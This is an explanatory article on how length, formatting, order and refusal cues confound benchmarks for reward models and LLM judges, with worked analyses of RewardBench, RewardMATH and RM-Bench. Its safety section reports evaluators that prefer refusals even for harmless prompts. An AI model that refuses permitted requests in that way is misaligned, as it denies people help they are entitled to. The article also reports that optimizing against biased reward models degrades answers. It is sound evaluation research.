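# Controlling length, formatting and presentation order in the answer pairs used to test AI evaluators

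## What a test pair is meant to measure, and how surface differences spoil it

Developers use reward models and language-model judges to grade the answers of other language models when human graders would be too slow or too expensive. These grades affect what a model learns in training and how it ranks against other models, so researchers test the graders too. The usual test is a set of paired answers where the researchers already know which answer is better, and the score is the share of pairs in which the grader picks it. That score becomes hard to interpret if the better answer also tends to be longer, more neatly formatted or presented first, because a grader can then pick it without judging quality.

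### Reward models, judges and test pairs

A reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark RewardBench, describes the usual training method. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then copy a language model, give it a final layer that outputs a single score, and train the copy to score the preferred answers higher. The training assumes the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the predicted probability that people prefer an answer scoring r₁ to one scoring r₂ is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

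The main use of these scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a training algorithm adjusts a language model so that its answers earn higher scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data and picking the best of several answers that a model gives to the same prompt.

A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to choose the better of two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the method, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. A judge can also grade one answer alone, but Zheng and colleagues warn that single grades may miss small differences between answers. Developers now use judges as well as reward models to provide training signals.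 A reward model receives one answer at a time, while a judge normally receives both at once.

A test pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled better. The better one is the chosen answer and the other is the rejected answer. The label may rest on something checkable, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, or on human votes. A reward model gets the pair right if it scores the chosen answer higher, and a judge gets it right by naming the chosen answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs an evaluator gets right, and coin-tossing earns 50%. (Malik and colleagues set one chosen answer against three rejected ones, which lowers chance to 25%.)

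Readers can conclude from an accuracy of 85% that an evaluator is good at recognising quality only if nothing else reliably distinguishes the two answers in each pair. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which said the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, which were true but unnecessary, raised the false sentence's score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

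### Confounds

A confound is a feature, other than the quality under test, that differs systematically between chosen and rejected answers. It is a property of the test set, whereas a bias, such as a preference for long answers, is a property of the evaluator. That preference raises the evaluator's score only if the chosen answers are systematically longer, and lowers it if the rejected answers are.

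Whether a feature counts as a confound also depends on what the test is for. Tone, for example, is what a test of politeness measures, but it is a confound in a test of factual accuracy. Length sometimes carries real information, since an answer that breaks off halfway is both shorter and worse. It becomes a confound when it predicts the label for reasons unrelated to quality. According to Liu and colleagues, this often happens because benchmark builders economize by taking the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. The two answers then differ in the models' writing habits as well as in quality.

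Length is the easiest confound to measure, but the direction of its effect varies across datasets and evaluators. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 public datasets in *JudgeProfile* and found that wordiness was associated with the preferred answer in Nectar and with the rejected answer in PPE Best-of-K. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. These are all older models, and there is no reason to expect their successors to all lean the same way.

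Formatting and tone include headings, bullet points, bold type and a warm or confident manner. Soumik found a stronger bias here. Given the same content in plain prose and in markdown (the simple markup that produces headings and lists), four of the five judges favoured the markdown, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators picked the markdown version only 57% of the time on average, against 73% to 97% for the four judges. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the four judges do not favour markdown mainly because it is easier to read.

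Presentation order is a property of the pair rather than of either answer, so it can affect only an evaluator that sees both answers at once. An ordinary reward model scores each answer separately and is unaffected. A judge with position bias favours the answer in a particular slot regardless of content, and if the chosen answer usually occupies that slot, the judge's accuracy rises even though it is no better at judging answers. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and an early Claude model in 24%. Soumik reports that the problem has become negligible, with bias scores of at most 0.04, but that test used two identical answers, which is an easy case. The judges of 2023 also called identical answers a tie, yet still changed their verdicts when the answers were only similar.

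### How a confound can reverse a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 100 test pairs and the better answer is the longer one in 80 of them. Evaluator A recognises the better answer in 60% of pairs, whatever the lengths, and picks the longer answer in the rest. Evaluator B recognises the better answer in 70% of pairs and guesses in the rest.

A gets 60 pairs right by recognition. In the other 40 it picks the longer answer, which is correct 80% of the time, so it gains another 32 and scores 92. B gets 70 right by recognition and half of the other 30 by luck, so it scores 85 and A looks clearly better on this benchmark.

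If the lengths are balanced so that the chosen answer is longer in exactly 50 pairs, A's habit does no better than a coin toss. A gains 20 from it instead of 32 and scores 80. B still scores 85, so the ranking reverses even though neither evaluator has changed.

| Chosen answer is longer in | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Always picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 pairs | 92 | 85 | 80 |
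| 50 of 100 pairs | 80 | 85 | 50 |
| 0 of 100 pairs | 60 | 85 | 0 |

The wrong evaluator can still come first with an imbalance smaller than 80 to 20. If the chosen answer is longer in a share q of the pairs, A scores 60 + 40q. This exceeds B's 85 when q is above 0.625, so it takes 63 pairs in 100 with a longer chosen answer.

Nobody could tell this from the accuracy score. An evaluator that recognised the better answer in 84% of pairs and guessed in the rest would also score 92 on average, and it would be a far better judge of quality than A. Collecting more pairs in the same way would make the 92 more precise, but it wouldn't help distinguish the two evaluators.

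Information about the pairs does help. One can split the results by length: A is right in all 80 pairs where the chosen answer is longer but in only 12 of the other 20, while B is expected to get 85% in both groups. One can also measure the accuracy of a content-blind predictor, a simple classifier given only surface features. Here the rule "pick the longer answer" is right in 80 of the 100 pairs. This is a practical concern, since Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that such predictors reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in public benchmarks.

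### The precedent in natural language inference

Researchers had met the same problem a few years earlier in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. To build the dataset SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a basic text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of them correctly, against 34% for always giving the most common label, because the workers tended to use words like "nobody" or "never" in contradictions and to write long neutral sentences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used the same method on ten datasets, beat the most-common-label baseline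 on six, and urged dataset builders to report the result routinely. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed having experts make small edits to existing test items, usually ones that change the correct answer, so that the old surface cues remain but no longer predict it. On ten datasets the models did worse on the edited items, by as much as 26 points, while people's scores fell by at most 7 on the four datasets where Gardner and colleagues checked. They cautioned that a contrast set can show that a model has failed to learn the task but can't confirm that it has learned it, since no set of edits covers every case.

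### The remedies

Gururangan and colleagues recommended balancing surface features across the labels rather than throwing out the easy items, because removing items can create new clues. If you remove every contradiction containing "no", for example, the word then appears mostly in the other two classes, which is a new clue to the label. Most remedies for test pairs also balance surface features in some way.

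Matching makes the two answers in a pair equal on a surface feature. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) takes the right and the wrong answer to each question from the same model, so that they don't differ in style as answers from two models would. The answers in a pair can still differ in length, and using one model may make the pairs unusually hard for that model, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

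A crossed design compares every style of the chosen answer with every style of the rejected one, so that style favours neither overall. Liu and colleagues wrote each answer in three styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. Both answers have the same style in three comparisons, the chosen answer has the more elaborate style in three, and the rejected answer has the more elaborate style in the other three.

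Reversing means deliberately giving the worse answer the surface feature that evaluators like. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) does this in the adversarial part of its benchmark, LLMBar, for instance by having a weaker model answer the instruction and a stronger source answer a similar but different one. Several evaluators scored below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because Zeng and colleagues had first discarded the pairs that ChatGPT-based evaluators mostly got right. A reversed test also rewards the opposite bias. An evaluator that recognised the better answer in 60% of pairs and picked the shorter one in the rest would score 100 on the bottom row of the table above.

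Counterbalancing means showing each pair in both orders, or using each order equally often, so that position favours neither answer. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times and otherwise called a tie, whereas Tan and colleagues treated contradictory verdicts as errors. Four answers can appear in 24 orders, so testers tend to shuffle them instead, as in the RewardBench 2 experiments of *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

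Statistical adjustment leaves the pairs unchanged and estimates what the score would have been if the feature had been balanced. Length-controlled win rates, which Soumik describes as an after-the-fact correction, are an example. In the 100 pairs above, A was right in 100% of the pairs with a longer chosen answer and 60% of the others. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average of 80%, which is what A scores when the lengths are balanced. But this works only because 20 pairs had a shorter chosen answer. If the chosen answer had been longer in all 100, any adjusted score would have rested on an untested assumption about how A behaves when the chosen answer is shorter.

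## RewardBench's chat and math pairs: right and wrong answers from different writers

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 as the first benchmark for reward models and tested more than 80 models on it. RewardBench 2 followed a year later, so the original scores are out of date. The original pairs are still worth studying because they contain confounds, even though the builders checked them by hand and tried to stop length from revealing the right answers.

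RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs in four sections. Chat (358 pairs) covers ordinary requests. Chat Hard (456) consists mostly of trick questions from LLMBar, Safety (740) is mainly about when to refuse, and Reasoning (1,431) covers math and code. A fifth section, Prior Sets, reuses older collections of human preferences and counts for half as much as the others:

overall score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + ½ × Prior Sets) / 4.5

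Within Reasoning, math and code count equally, although there are 447 math pairs and 984 code pairs. The math pairs make up one ninth of the overall score. If a stylistic cue raised a reward model's accuracy on them from 50% to 95%, the model's overall score would rise by 5 points. That is about the gap between fifth place (81.4) and tenth place (76.1) among the open models in the original ranking.

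Lambert and colleagues assembled most of the pairs from existing answers. The chosen and rejected answers often came from different writers, such as a strong model and a weak one, or a person and a machine, and checking the pairs by hand did not reduce the differences between the writers' habits. Lambert and colleagues warned that the format of the reasoning pairs in particular might contain spurious correlations.

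### The chat pairs

Most of the Chat section comes from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions with answers from many models. AlpacaEval gives each model a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a reference model, in this case OpenAI's Davinci003. Lambert and colleagues used the win rates to choose three pairs of writers:

- **Easy** (100 pairs) sets GPT-4 Turbo, with a win rate of 97.7%, against Alpaca 7B, with 26.5%.
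- **Length** (95 pairs) sets Llama 2 Chat 70B (92.7%) against Guanaco 13B (52.6%).
- **Hard** (95 pairs) sets Tülu 2 DPO 70B (95.0%) against Davinci003 (50.0%).

The other 68 chat pairs come from MT-Bench and have no fixed pair of writers. GPT-4 had rated the chosen answer in each pair 9 or 10 out of 10 and the rejected answer much lower. This avoids comparing two particular styles, but GPT-4's own preferences influence the labels.

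The Length subset was an attempt at matching. Llama 2 Chat's answers average 1,790 characters and Guanaco's 1,774, so neither writer is longer on the whole. Equal averages don't make the answers in each pair equal, though, and they don't even guarantee that each writer is longer about half the time. Suppose Llama 2 Chat wrote exactly 1,790 characters for each of ten prompts, while Guanaco wrote 1,600 for nine of them and 3,340 for the tenth. The averages would be 1,790 and 1,774, as in RewardBench, but the rule "pick the longer answer" would be right nine times out of ten. (The published averages also seem to describe each model's answers in general, as the win rates do, and not the 95 pairs that ended up in the subset.)

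Every chosen answer in this subset is by Llama 2 Chat and every rejected one is by Guanaco, so the answers would still differ in style even if their lengths matched perfectly. An evaluator that always preferred Llama 2 Chat's style would score 100% without assessing quality.

The scores of four evaluators show how much the choice of writers matters. The evaluators are PairRM, a small model that compares two answers directly; Claude 3 Opus, used as a prompted judge; Tülu 2 DPO 70B, an open chat model; and the Beaver 7B reward model from the PKU-Alignment group.

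| Evaluator | Easy | Length | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 96.0 | 75.8 | 97.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.0 | 84.2 | 98.9 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 98.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Beaver 7B reward model | 98.0 | 63.2 | 100.0 |

PairRM got 93 of the 95 Hard pairs right but only 72 of the 95 Length pairs. Claude 3 Opus dropped from 94 correct to 80, and Beaver from 95 to 60. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.9% on Hard to 89.5% on Length, and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 99.5% to 80.5%.

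These drops suggest that the evaluators were relying on length. The rejected answers in Easy and Hard come from older models that tended to answer briefly, so a preference for longer answers raises scores there and should help much less in Length. A narrower gap in quality seems a poor explanation, since the win rates are 45 points apart in Hard and 40 in Length. If the judge behind those win rates also favoured long answers, the true gap in Hard is smaller than 45 points. Hard would then be the more difficult subset on quality alone, which would make the high scores on it more suspicious.

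But the comparison can't prove that length caused the drop. Going from Hard to Length changes both writers as well as the length gap, so an evaluator that marked down Llama 2 Chat's answers for some other reason would show the same drop. Lambert and colleagues said the question needed more detailed statistical tests, and noted that more than ten models still scored above 90% on Length.

Tülu is one of these, and its 98.9% at least shows that an evaluator could get almost all the Length labels right. Its 100% on Hard is much less impressive, because Tülu wrote all the chosen answers in that subset. The model comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that needs no separate reward model. To use a DPO model as an evaluator, one compares the probability π that it assigns to an answer with the probability π_ref that the same model assigned before the preference training:

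score = β × log(π / π_ref)

The constant β is positive, and a further term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The average score over answers that the model generates itself can't be negative, because it equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the training moved the model. The average over other writers' answers can be negative. A DPO model therefore tends to rate its own writing highly, and we learn little about its judgement when it does.

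### The math pairs and the code pairs

The 447 math pairs use competition problems from the dataset MATH. The chosen answer is the human-written reference solution. The rejected answer, which Lambert and colleagues took from the dataset PRM800K, is a failed attempt by a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on mathematics. Human writers tend to skip steps that GPT-4 spells out, so the correct solutions are systematically shorter.

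The code pairs, by contrast, are almost perfectly matched in length and style, because the two programs often differ by only one or two tokens (words or fragments of words). The pairs come from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 problems in each of six programming languages, with a working program and a buggy one for each problem.

| Evaluator | Math pairs | Code pairs (average of six languages) |
|---|---|---|
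| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 98.7 | 96 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1.4B | 95.1 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 97 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.1 | 96 |
| PairRM | 33.3 | 65 |
| Beaver 7B reward model | 8.7 | 60 |

Beaver preferred the wrong solution in 91% of the math pairs. If the two solutions differed only in correctness, an evaluator that knew no mathematics should score about 50%, so Beaver was responding to something that separates the right solutions from the wrong ones almost perfectly. That was probably not correctness, because Beaver would have had to recognise the right solution and then reject it. Reversing its verdicts would give 91% accuracy, probably without any ability to judge mathematics. A preference for longer answers would explain Beaver's low math score and also its chat scores, which are near-perfect in Easy and Hard and much lower in Length.

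The same difference in style can also help an evaluator. OpenAssistant's model has only 1.4 billion parameters and is not much better than chance on code, yet it beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics by more than 20 points. It probably favored the human solutions for some reason other than their correctness. A general preference for short answers doesn't explain this well, since the model scored 95.0% on the Easy chat pairs, so the cue may have been something about how people write mathematics. A RewardBench math score, whether high or low, could therefore reflect the evaluator's skill or its stylistic preferences.

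For most evaluators the code scores are easier to interpret, because the two answers in each pair differ in little besides correctness. But one small OpenAssistant model (DeBERTa v3 large) scored 100% on Python and 0.6% on C++. No level of programming ability would produce both scores, so either the C++ and Python pairs contain some tiny regular difference, or there was a fault in processing them. Near-identical pairs also test a narrow skill. Spotting a single wrong token is useful, but users more often want to know which of two quite different programs is better.

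### RewardMATH: a rewritten solution against nine wrong ones

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, identified two faults in the math pairs. The correct and incorrect solutions looked different, and each problem had only one wrong solution, so a verdict might depend on the peculiarities of a single example. They also cited findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong.

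Their alternative, RewardMATH, has 483 problems and changes both the correct and the wrong solutions. GPT-4 rewrote each correct solution to fill in steps that the human author had skipped, which brings the step count closer to that of a typical machine-written solution. Each problem also has nine wrong solutions from a range of models. An evaluator passes a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, so random scoring would pass 10% of the problems.

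Because this rule is strict, Kim and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the correct solution's position in the evaluator's ranking, averaged over all problems. An evaluator that always ranked the correct solution second would pass no problems but would score 0.5 on this measure.

*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an Nvidia paper that developed its own math reward models, reports that models could score above 95% on RewardBench's math pairs, but most of them scored about 30% or less on RewardMATH. It too notes that the human solutions in RewardBench are shorter and less detailed than the machine-written ones.

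Prompted judges that graded one solution at a time did even worse, and most of those outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero. This is below the 10% expected from random scoring because the judges often gave all ten solutions the same grade, and a tie counts as a failure. Tying solutions is a weakness in an evaluator, but a different one from preferring wrong solutions, and a judge comparing two solutions directly might not have it.

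The order of the models changed too. OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter model, one of the best on RewardBench's math pairs, now ranked below a later version of Beaver that had been last on RewardBench. A natural conclusion is that the old scores mostly reflected style and the new ones reflect the models' actual ability.

### How much of the fall comes from the format

That conclusion is premature, because preferring the correct solution to all nine wrong ones is harder than preferring it to one. Suppose an evaluator picks the correct solution in 87% of single pairs, and its errors are independent. It would prefer the correct solution to all nine wrong ones with probability 0.87⁹, or about 29%. An evaluator with no stylistic bias could therefore score well in one format and very poorly in the other.

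The independence assumption strongly affects the result and is unlikely to hold, because all nine comparisons for a problem involve the same correct solution. If the evaluator gives that solution an unusually low score, it will probably lose several comparisons at once, so the errors fall on fewer problems and more problems have none. A simple alternative is to assume that the scores of correct and wrong solutions follow two bell curves with the same spread, one shifted above the other. The single-pair accuracy determines the shift, which can then be used to calculate how often the correct solution beats all nine wrong ones.

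| Accuracy on single pairs | Problems passed, if errors are independent | Problems passed, with bell-curve scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 75% | 8% | 33% |
| 87% | 29% | 54% |
| 95% | 63% | 77% |

The first row shows why independence is a poor assumption. An evaluator that scores at random passes 10% of the problems, not 0.2%.

Whatever the pattern of errors, an evaluator with accuracy p on single pairs must pass a share of problems between 1 − 9(1 − p) (or 0, if that is negative) and p. The share is 1 − 9(1 − p) when no problem has more than one error, and p when the evaluator loses all nine comparisons on some problems and none on the rest.

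At 95% accuracy, the lower limit is 55%, so the format alone can't explain a model's fall from 95% on RewardBench to 30% on RewardMATH. The model must also have become less accurate on single pairs. Passing 30% of the problems implies a single-pair accuracy of at most 92%, or about 87% if errors are independent and about 73% if scores follow a bell curve. I would attribute most of the 65-point fall to the format and perhaps 8 to 22 points to the change of solutions.

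The change in ranking supports the same conclusion. A harder format lowers every model's score, but it shouldn't move a model from near the top to below the one that had been last. Kim and colleagues also found that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the math performance of language models optimized using the reward models, while RewardBench's math scores showed almost no correlation. High scorers on RewardBench, including OpenAssistant's small model, were often prone to overoptimization, where pushing for a higher reward eventually makes the answers worse.

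Other work supports the idea that RewardMATH measures mathematical ability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between models' scores on the MATH test and on RewardMATH, though it tested only eight open models, all from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. *reWordBench*, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, found that reward models score lower when the inputs are reworded without changing the right answer, so wording had been contributing to scores on the original benchmarks.

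None of this separates the effect of matching the solutions from the effect of using nine of them. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, recommends both keeping the differences in length and step count small and making several comparisons per problem.

### Single pairs from RewardMATH

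The cleanest way to separate the two effects is to keep RewardMATH's solutions but present them in pairs, rather than one correct solution against nine wrong ones. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, though their purpose was to test judges that can run code and search the web. For each of the 483 problems, they paired the correct solution with one of the nine wrong ones, chosen at random, which returns chance accuracy to 50%.

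GPT-4o, given a simple prompt asking for the better answer, chose correctly in 75.4% of these pairs. A similarly simple GPT-4o judge had scored over 90% on RewardBench's math pairs. Both tests use the same format, so the loss of about 15 points must come from the solutions themselves. Changing the format would lower this judge's score more, because according to the table above, an evaluator with 75% accuracy on single pairs would pass only 8% to 33% of the problems in the one-against-nine format.

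The 15 points are a rough figure for several reasons. The wrong solutions changed along with the correct ones and may contain subtler mistakes. The prompt also has a large effect, since GPT-4o's accuracy on the RewardMATH pairs rose to 87.9% when Findeis and colleagues used a longer prompt that tells the judge to work out its own answer first. Lambert and colleagues had measured GPT-4o at 72.5% on the RewardBench math pairs, far below the 90% that Findeis and colleagues obtained, so a comparison across the two papers would have suggested no loss. Finally, GPT-4o sees both solutions when it judges, and reward models may have lost more or less accuracy than it did.

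RewardMATH doesn't entirely remove the difference between writers, either. Its correct solutions are in GPT-4's style, while the wrong ones come from various models. If GPT-4o favours writing that resembles its own, that preference should have raised its score on RewardMATH, so it doesn't explain why the score fell. But it could inflate GPT-4o's score relative to other evaluators' scores.

Findeis and colleagues found signs of such a preference in code. They took 310 competition programming problems, each with a correct human-written program, and had GPT-4 generate attempts until each problem had a failing one. RewardBench's math pairs are built the same way, with a correct answer from a person and a wrong one from GPT-4. Judges built on GPT models chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, whereas GPT-4o had scored above 97% on RewardBench's code pairs, where the two programs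 are nearly identical. The competition problems are much harder, but difficulty alone should only lower accuracy to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The judges must therefore have favored something in the failing programs, and Findeis and colleagues suggest it may have been the familiar style of a GPT model. When the judges could run the code, their accuracy rose to just over 70%.

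## RewardBench's safety pairs: recognising a refusal or judging a request

In nearly all of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs, one answer refuses the request and the other carries it out, which is a more obvious cue than the writing styles in its math pairs. Whether refusing is right should depend on the request, but the refusal is the correct choice in most of these pairs, so an evaluator can score well by picking refusals and ignoring what the user asked for.

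### Where the pairs come from

Lambert and colleagues built two subsets of 100 pairs each, one for dangerous requests and one for offensive requests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the prompts, starting from human-written examples. The chosen answers are GPT-3.5's refusals, which were more varied and detailed than GPT-4's. The rejected answers come from Dolphin 2.0, an "uncensored" version of the open model Mistral 7B, and people checked that these answers were harmful.

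A third subset has 136 questions from Do Not Answer, a dataset of questions that a responsible model should decline. For each question, the rejected answer is one that the dataset's builders flagged as harmful, and the chosen answer is harmless.

The last two subsets use XSTest, a suite of 450 prompts for detecting models that refuse too readily. Of these, 200 are harmful and 250 are harmless but contain alarming words, such as a question about bombing the enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3. For harmful prompts, the chosen answer refuses, at least in part, and the rejected answer complies. These roles are reversed for harmless prompts. Lambert and colleagues kept all 250 harmless prompts but only 154 of the harmful ones, because no model would answer the other 46 and writing harmful answers by hand wasn't feasible. The remaining harmful prompts are probably somewhat milder than the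 original 200.

Refusals are easy to spot because they tend to open with an apology and to be shorter than a set of instructions. For every harmless XSTest prompt that no model had refused, Lambert and colleagues used the same stock refusal, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that."

### A rule that never reads the request

An evaluator that always prefers the answer that refuses would get 490 of the 740 pairs right, or 66%. It would score 100% on four of the five subsets (the 100 dangerous pairs, the 100 offensive pairs, the 136 from Do Not Answer and the 154 harmful XSTest pairs) and 0% on the fifth. An evaluator that always prefers the answer that complies would score 34%.

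The 66% is an upper limit because a chosen answer in Do Not Answer only has to be harmless, so it might correct a false assumption or give general advice instead of refusing. If the refusal rule were right in only three quarters of those pairs, it would score 62% overall.

The rule of always preferring refusals scores even higher with the weights behind the published averages. Lambert and colleagues say they weight each subset by its number of pairs, but the averages for all eight models in their summary of the safety results can be reproduced only by swapping the two XSTest weights, giving 250 to the harmful prompts and 154 to the harmless ones. The mistake seems to be in the averaging, not the counts. One model's 80.5% on the harmful prompts is 124 out of 154, for example, and no whole number out of 250 gives that figure. With the swapped weights, the rule scores 79%, slightly above the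 published safety score of Tülu 2 DPO 13B (78.2) and well above that of Llama 3 70B Instruct (69.2).

### Two opposite habits

The harmless XSTest prompts make the section informative because they are the only ones where refusing is wrong. The table adds the open chat model Qwen1.5-14B-Chat and two open reward models, UltraRM 13B and Eurus RM 7B, to the evaluators already introduced. The Beaver cost model is a companion to the Beaver reward model, and its developers trained it to measure harmfulness. The last column uses the actual numbers of pairs as weights.

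| Evaluator | Dangerous | Offensive | Do Not Answer | XSTest harmful | XSTest harmless | Published average | Average by number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Beaver 7B cost model | 99.0 | 100.0 | 76.5 | 99.4 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 73.5 |
| Eurus RM 7B | 70.0 | 72.0 | 58.1 | 93.5 | 94.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0 | 83.0 | 90.4 | 80.5 | 41.6 | 76.3 | 71.2 |
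| UltraRM 13B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 37.5 | 66.2 | 94.8 | 54.3 | 58.0 |

Qwen preferred the refusal for 93 of the 100 dangerous requests, but also for 146 of the 250 harmless ones. UltraRM preferred the harmful answer for 82 of the 100 dangerous requests, but was right on 94.8% of the harmless ones. (The full results put UltraRM's accuracy at 30.0% on dangerous requests and 94.4% on harmless ones, instead of 18.0% and 94.8%, but the pattern is the same.) Each model would look like a good judge of safety if it were tested only on the kind of request it handles well, which is dangerous requests for Qwen and harmless ones for UltraRM.

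Two models can have similar pooled scores but treat harmless prompts very differently. The Beaver cost model and Eurus have almost the same published average, 81.8 and 81.2, but the cost model wrongly scores refusals higher for about two thirds of the harmless prompts, and Eurus does so for about one in twenty. Correcting the weights lowers the cost model's average by 8 points and leaves Eurus's unchanged. The pooled score therefore depends heavily on how many harmless prompts the builders happened to include.

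Training data can shift an evaluator towards one habit without improving its judgement. The alpha and beta versions of Zephyr 7B, another open chat model, differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. Lambert and colleagues attribute alpha's higher safety score to the removal of refusals from the data. Alpha scored 48.0 on dangerous requests and 58.0 on offensive ones, against 30.0 and 32.0 for beta. On the harmless prompts, they scored almost the same, at 96.8 and 97.6.

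A low safety score isn't always a fault, either. Some developers leave safety to a separate classifier, and Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may be unfair to a reward model designed for such a system. But a developer who relies on the reward model alone needs to know which habit the model has.

### Scoring look-alike prompts together

XSTest includes its harmful prompts as contrasts to its harmless ones, so one could score more strictly by matching each harmful prompt with a harmless look-alike and giving the evaluator a point only if it gets both right. An evaluator that always prefers refusals would then score 0, as would one that always prefers compliance, and one that guesses would score 25%.

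If an evaluator is right on a share *a* of the harmful prompts and a share *b* of the harmless ones, its joint score must lie between *a* + *b* − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *b*. With the XSTest accuracies above, the Beaver cost model would score about 35% and Eurus between 88% and 94%. These figures are illustrative, since RewardBench doesn't match each harmful prompt with a harmless one and has more harmless prompts than harmful.

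Reporting the two accuracies separately would already show that difference, but joint scoring also helps when an evaluator's habit varies by topic. An evaluator might always prefer refusals when a prompt mentions weapons and compliance when it mentions drugs. If half the couples concern each topic, it gets 50% of the harmful prompts and 50% of the harmless prompts right, the same as expected from guessing. But it gets exactly one prompt right in every couple, so its joint score is 0, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

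### Why matching doesn't work here

The obvious objection to calling refusal a confound is that these pairs are meant to test whether to refuse. When someone asks how to get past a bank's security system, the better answer is better because it refuses. Matching the answers on refusal would mean comparing two refusals or two sets of instructions, and neither comparison would show whether the evaluator can judge when refusing is right.

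This objection seems correct for any single pair. The problem is that across the whole collection, refusing is right about twice as often as it is wrong. Balancing the requests so that refusing is right half the time would fix this, because an evaluator would then have to use the prompt to do better than chance. Giving the two kinds of request equal weight in the score also holds a rule that ignores the prompt to chance, and it takes much less work than collecting more pairs.

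Harmless prompts need to resemble the harmful ones as well as balance them. If they were all about gardening, an evaluator could score well by preferring refusals whenever it saw an alarming word. An evaluator that does this loses points on XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain such words, but the dangerous, offensive and Do Not Answer subsets have no harmless look-alikes of their own.

### RM-Bench keeps the harmless prompts

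Liu and colleagues use 157 harmless prompts from XSTest and 284 harmful ones from XSTest, Do Not Answer and the refusals data behind RewardBench. Their published safety scores equal the unweighted average of the scores on the two groups, so an evaluator that always prefers refusals scores 50%. It would have scored 64% if the groups were weighted by number of prompts.

| Evaluator | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Safety score |
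|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Reward Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 38.5 | 91.9 | 65.2 |
| Tülu 2.5 DPO 13B, Chatbot Arena version | 90.0 | 34.5 | 62.3 |

(Liu and colleagues print 85.9 for StableLM on the harmful prompts, but the three results behind that average give 91.9, which also fits the overall score.)

Equal weights stop either habit from earning a good score, but the resulting score doesn't show which habit an evaluator has. StableLM and this version of Tülu score three points apart but fail in opposite ways. Skywork does well on both groups, so it can't be relying on refusals alone.

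RM-Bench also varies the length and formatting of its refusals, because it writes every answer in three styles. For the question about bank security, the shortest refusal is a single sentence, while the most elaborate has headings and suggests contacting the bank. SOLAR 10.7B, an open chat model, preferred the refusal in 95.7% of comparisons when it was plainer than the harmful answer, but in only 46.7% when it was more elaborate. A Tülu 2.5 reward model trained on Stack Exchange data showed the opposite pattern, with 16.6% when the refusal was plainer and 86.2% when it was more elaborate. The requests were the same in both cases, so either model's safety score is weak evidence of how it judges harmful requests.

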